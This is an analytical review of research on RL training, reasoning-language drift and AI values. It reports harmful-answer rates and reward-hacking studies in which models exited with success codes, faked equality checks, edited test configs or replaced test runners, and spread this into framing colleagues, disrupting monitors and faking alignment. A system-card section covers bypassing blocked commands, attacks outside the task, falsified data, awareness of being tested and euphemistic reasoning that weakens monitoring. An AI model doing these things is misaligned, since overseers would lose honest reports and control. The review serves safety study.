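The step from "unrewarded" to "may give way" can be stated mathematically. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyze the model that RLVR with a KL penalty would produce if training reached its ideal endpoint. They treat each response as following one of many possible paths. A path r has a chance g(r) of earning the reward and a chance s(r) of being safe. At the endpoint, the probability of each path is its starting probability multiplied by

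w(r) = exp(g(r) / β),

and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. It follows that

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was.

Suppose 90% of a model's attempts follow a rule and half of those succeed. With a very weak penalty, training comes close to keeping only the successful attempts. If attempts that break the rule also succeed half the time, 90% of the successes still follow the rule. If attempts that break the rule always succeed, the share that follows it falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

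By this reasoning, a habit that doesn't affect the reward changes only by chance or through a correlation with success. The same applies to language. When Llama-3.2-3B switched from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy rose, English had probably been associated with right answers. For values, then, the relevant fact is whether misconduct helps a model earn its reward, which it may do in a badly tested coding task but seldom does in an arithmetic problem.

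The formula is seriously limited because it treats every prompt separately, so under it a reward for mathematics would not change answers about explosives. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to another. The small Google model trained by Barzdukas and colleagues began reasoning in Chinese even on questions where Chinese led it to refuse, because reasoning in Chinese had been rewarded on other questions.

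Still, some habits are stable under reward. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. A Qwen2.5-32B base model never wrote the word in 424,454 sampled tokens. Pure RL raised its score on the MATH-500 problems from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet afterward it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The low starting score was partly due to the prompt format, but the model evidently improved a lot without acquiring the habit. Olmo-3-7B already used the word about five times per thousand tokens, and pure RL raised this to nearly 13. In these models, RL amplified the habit if it was already present but rarely created it.

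A KL penalty can also preserve habits that serve no purpose. A commenter on 1a3orn's post described a program trained to land a simulated spacecraft. After landing, it keeps firing its rockets at random, because its original behavior was random and the penalty discourages departures from that behavior. A penalty might similarly preserve polite and cautious phrasing in a model whose choices had changed, if the phrasing did not reduce the model's reward.

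### Harmful answers before and after RLVR

Cho and colleagues also tested behavior by giving Qwen2.5 models 1,418 prompts that asked for hateful, dangerous or otherwise harmful content. They used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not, and compared each model with the version it had started from. The table combines their five sets of prompts, weighted by size.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
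|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
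| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The models in the first three rows are the closest to R1-Zero because they went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The "Instruct" models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

On average, harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR leaves safety essentially unchanged, which describes the average better than the individual models. Four of the six RLVR models gave harmful answers more often than before, and the average fell only because of the two built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the increases were small enough to be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate on the largest set of prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase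 nearly four times its standard error.

These results are evidence against a strong form of the inference. If rewarding only right answers removed a model's restraint, harmful answers should have risen sharply. Instead, they changed less than under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which did far more damage to safety here even though it controls wording closely. A training method can therefore change a model's conduct while keeping its language close to human examples.

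The results are weaker evidence about values in general. A base model can fail to give a harmful answer because it rambles or misreads the request, and a model trained heavily on mathematics may give a useless answer to a question about weapons for reasons unrelated to its values. The researchers also stopped their own training runs early and used models far smaller than R1-Zero. They didn't measure language drift, so the results don't show whether the models whose language drifted most were also the ones whose behavior worsened.

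Safety ratings for R1 don't show how R1-Zero would behave, because R1's training included a reward for harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's safety without extra filters as moderate, comparable to a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

Pretraining can instill values that carry over to new situations, which the first step of the inference requires. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose training promoted a written constitution, or set of principles, from the first token. These models chose better-aligned actions in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, and they ranked values such as truthfulness differently. Models that received the same kind of training only in a later phase showed no such improvement on the dilemmas. These results don't show whether values taught this early would withstand RLVR better than values added later.

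### Reward hacking and misconduct in plain English

If a model's values can change while its language stays ordinary, readable text doesn't guarantee that its values are unchanged. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

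The researchers made a model aware of ways to cheat on programming tests, either through the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, models that learned to cheat showed strong and consistent misalignment on all the evaluations, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned, though none of these had been the task in training.

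Three measures reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is especially informative because the model can still cheat and collect the same reward, but the prompt changes what the cheating means. Cheating against instructions may teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, which cheating with permission need not do.

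Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the design with open models at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models could cheat on the tests by ending the program with a code that signals success, returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or altering the testing program's configuration. In one version, they trained the models first on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats, then to follow instructions, and finally on programming problems. Passing the tests earned four points, and using the required reasoning format earned one.

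The table shows the runs from this version in which the model learned to cheat. The overall score is the average of six tests of misaligned behavior, and the last columns show two of these tests.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
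| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, which had the highest score, the test for framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues found cheating easy to produce but misalignment inconsistent, and two larger comparisons make the link between them less clear. Olmo 32B became more misaligned after training on the documents alone, before any RL, which Anthropic had not found. An Olmo 7B comparison model trained the same way but with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating was less certain there.

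The misconduct they did count was readable. Their grading model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked an answer as misaligned only if it showed clearly harmful intent, deception, power-seeking or something similar, and marked gibberish and confusion as aligned. Drifted language could therefore have caused the grader to miss misconduct, but not to flag harmless answers. The models misbehaved without needing new language, as Facebook's negotiating agents did when they feigned interest.

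The inference concerns values that don't affect the reward, whereas these experiments rewarded cheating. The spread from cheating on tests to framing colleagues fits the idea that rewarding one habit can also produce related habits, but it doesn't show that values decay when they don't affect the reward.

Even when training rewards cheating, it doesn't always lead to other misbehavior. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 by RL on a more varied collection of coding tasks, with no documents or prompts describing the cheats and no KL penalty. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On the six Anthropic tests, however, both models scored close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor,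 as it had before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a character. The synthetic documents may have mattered in the other studies, because those documents present reward hacking as a single trait that a model could associate with a malicious persona. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. The models' values seem to depend on what the training examples suggest about the model, as well as on which actions earn reward.

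Some language drift appeared toward the end of the GPT-OSS run, when the model started writing random tokens in a small share of its attempts. Yudelson and Ivanov sensibly discarded that part of the run in case it reflected a training fault, so their tests of conduct don't cover the versions whose language had begun to break down.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and conduct

In the opposite case, a model's reasoning would become harder to read without its conduct getting worse. OpenAI reports something like this for GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and separately as harder to monitor. The details come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which mostly reports OpenAI's own tests.

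| Test of conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a reviewer that blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past an access error or policy warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted server outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

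The office figures are for models without the default confirmation policy, which specifies when to ask the user first. With that policy, the gap is narrower, at 8.0% versus 3.0%.

By contrast, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol in one set of tests, where a second model tries to detect misconduct or hidden influences from the chain of thought alone. The second model succeeded less often with Astra for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter chains, which leave out evidence. Much of the gap closed where Astra wrote as much as Sol.

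Leaving out a sentence isn't strictly language drift, because the wording hasn't changed. Comparing two models also can't isolate the effect of reward as a before-and-after test could. But the two models' wording did differ on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's language mildly euphemistic and doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's wording resembles the euphemisms the commenter worried about, and it was in normal English.

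Astra also gained control over the form of its reasoning. Researchers told models to follow a rule in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra's ability to do this grew during RL, although OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the reasoning text. If a model can choose how its reasoning looks, that appearance is weaker evidence of either good or bad values.

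Astra's better conduct doesn't refute the original argument either. OpenAI trained it on examples of how to apply the company's written principles, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions during training. So the reward acted on conduct and mostly not on the reasoning text. Conduct improved and the reasoning became less informative, as both sides would predict. Opponents can say that the change in the reasoning text didn't signal worse values, but defenders can reply that OpenAI didn't neglect these values in training, so the case never tested their claim.

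The conduct scores should also be discounted somewhat. OpenAI identified misconduct in the simulated coding tasks partly by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same actions. The tests of the blocked command and the planted server are less affected because they depend on actions. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

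Outside evaluators' results were more mixed. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software outside the task in 60 of 499 attempts, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced its actions. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, both because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

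The LessWrong post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some behavior OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign. A model that recognizes tests and writes little about its intentions would score well whether or not it had good values.

Losing readable chains of thought removes a means of checking a model's values, even if the values stay the same. This is the strongest practical reason to care about readable reasoning, and it doesn't require drift to reveal anything about values. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes him as writing that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

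### The missing experiment

Researchers could test directly whether a change of language signals a change of values by training copies of one base model on the same problems, with the same reward for correct answers. Only half of the copies would also have to keep their reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers would then compare both groups' values with the base model's.

In the nearest existing comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B to cheat with no KL penalty and with a penalty of β = 0.02. The overall misalignment scores were 4.0% and 4.3%, and both models framed a colleague in 18% of cases. In a related pair of runs, the penalty made the reasoning less honest. The two models cheated at similar rates, but the one trained with the penalty was substantially more likely to work through a genuine solution in its chain of thought and then submit a cheat. The researchers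 draw no firm conclusion from so few runs, but they suspect from other runs that a higher penalty may reduce misalignment.

A KL penalty is also poorly suited to this question because it discourages changes in conduct as well as wording. If the penalty affected values, that wouldn't show that language was responsible. A language-consistency reward is better suited, provided researchers also check that another model or a person can follow the reasoning. A third group of models should receive an equally large reward for something unrelated to language, a control that DeepSeek's ablation lacked.

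The problems should come in two versions. One can be solved only honestly, and tests whether neglected values decay by themselves. The other can also be solved by cheating, and tests whether a language constraint stops rewarded misconduct from spreading. Each combination needs several runs, because Golechha and colleagues' two runs of Olmo 7B gave rates of 65% and 39% on the same test.

The tests of a model's values would have to work even when its language has drifted. A grader that marks gibberish as aligned would favor the unconstrained models, and one that marks it as misaligned would favor the constrained ones. Tests should score actions and final answers written in readable language, and the grader should not see the chain of thought. They should include requests for harmful help and dilemmas that were not used in training. The base model should take the same tests, with examples in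 the prompt to help it answer in the required form.

If values worsen only in the unconstrained group, language drift probably contributes to the damage. If they worsen equally in both groups, the constraint has removed only a visible sign of the problem, and readable reasoning would be falsely reassuring. If values hold steady in both groups while language drifts in one, drift is a poor warning sign of changing values, at least in that model. There could still be a weaker connection, in which the unconstrained runs that drift furthest also change most in conduct. Finding it would require many more runs than any of these studies had, and a measure of drift that doesn't count improved accuracy as a departure from human language.
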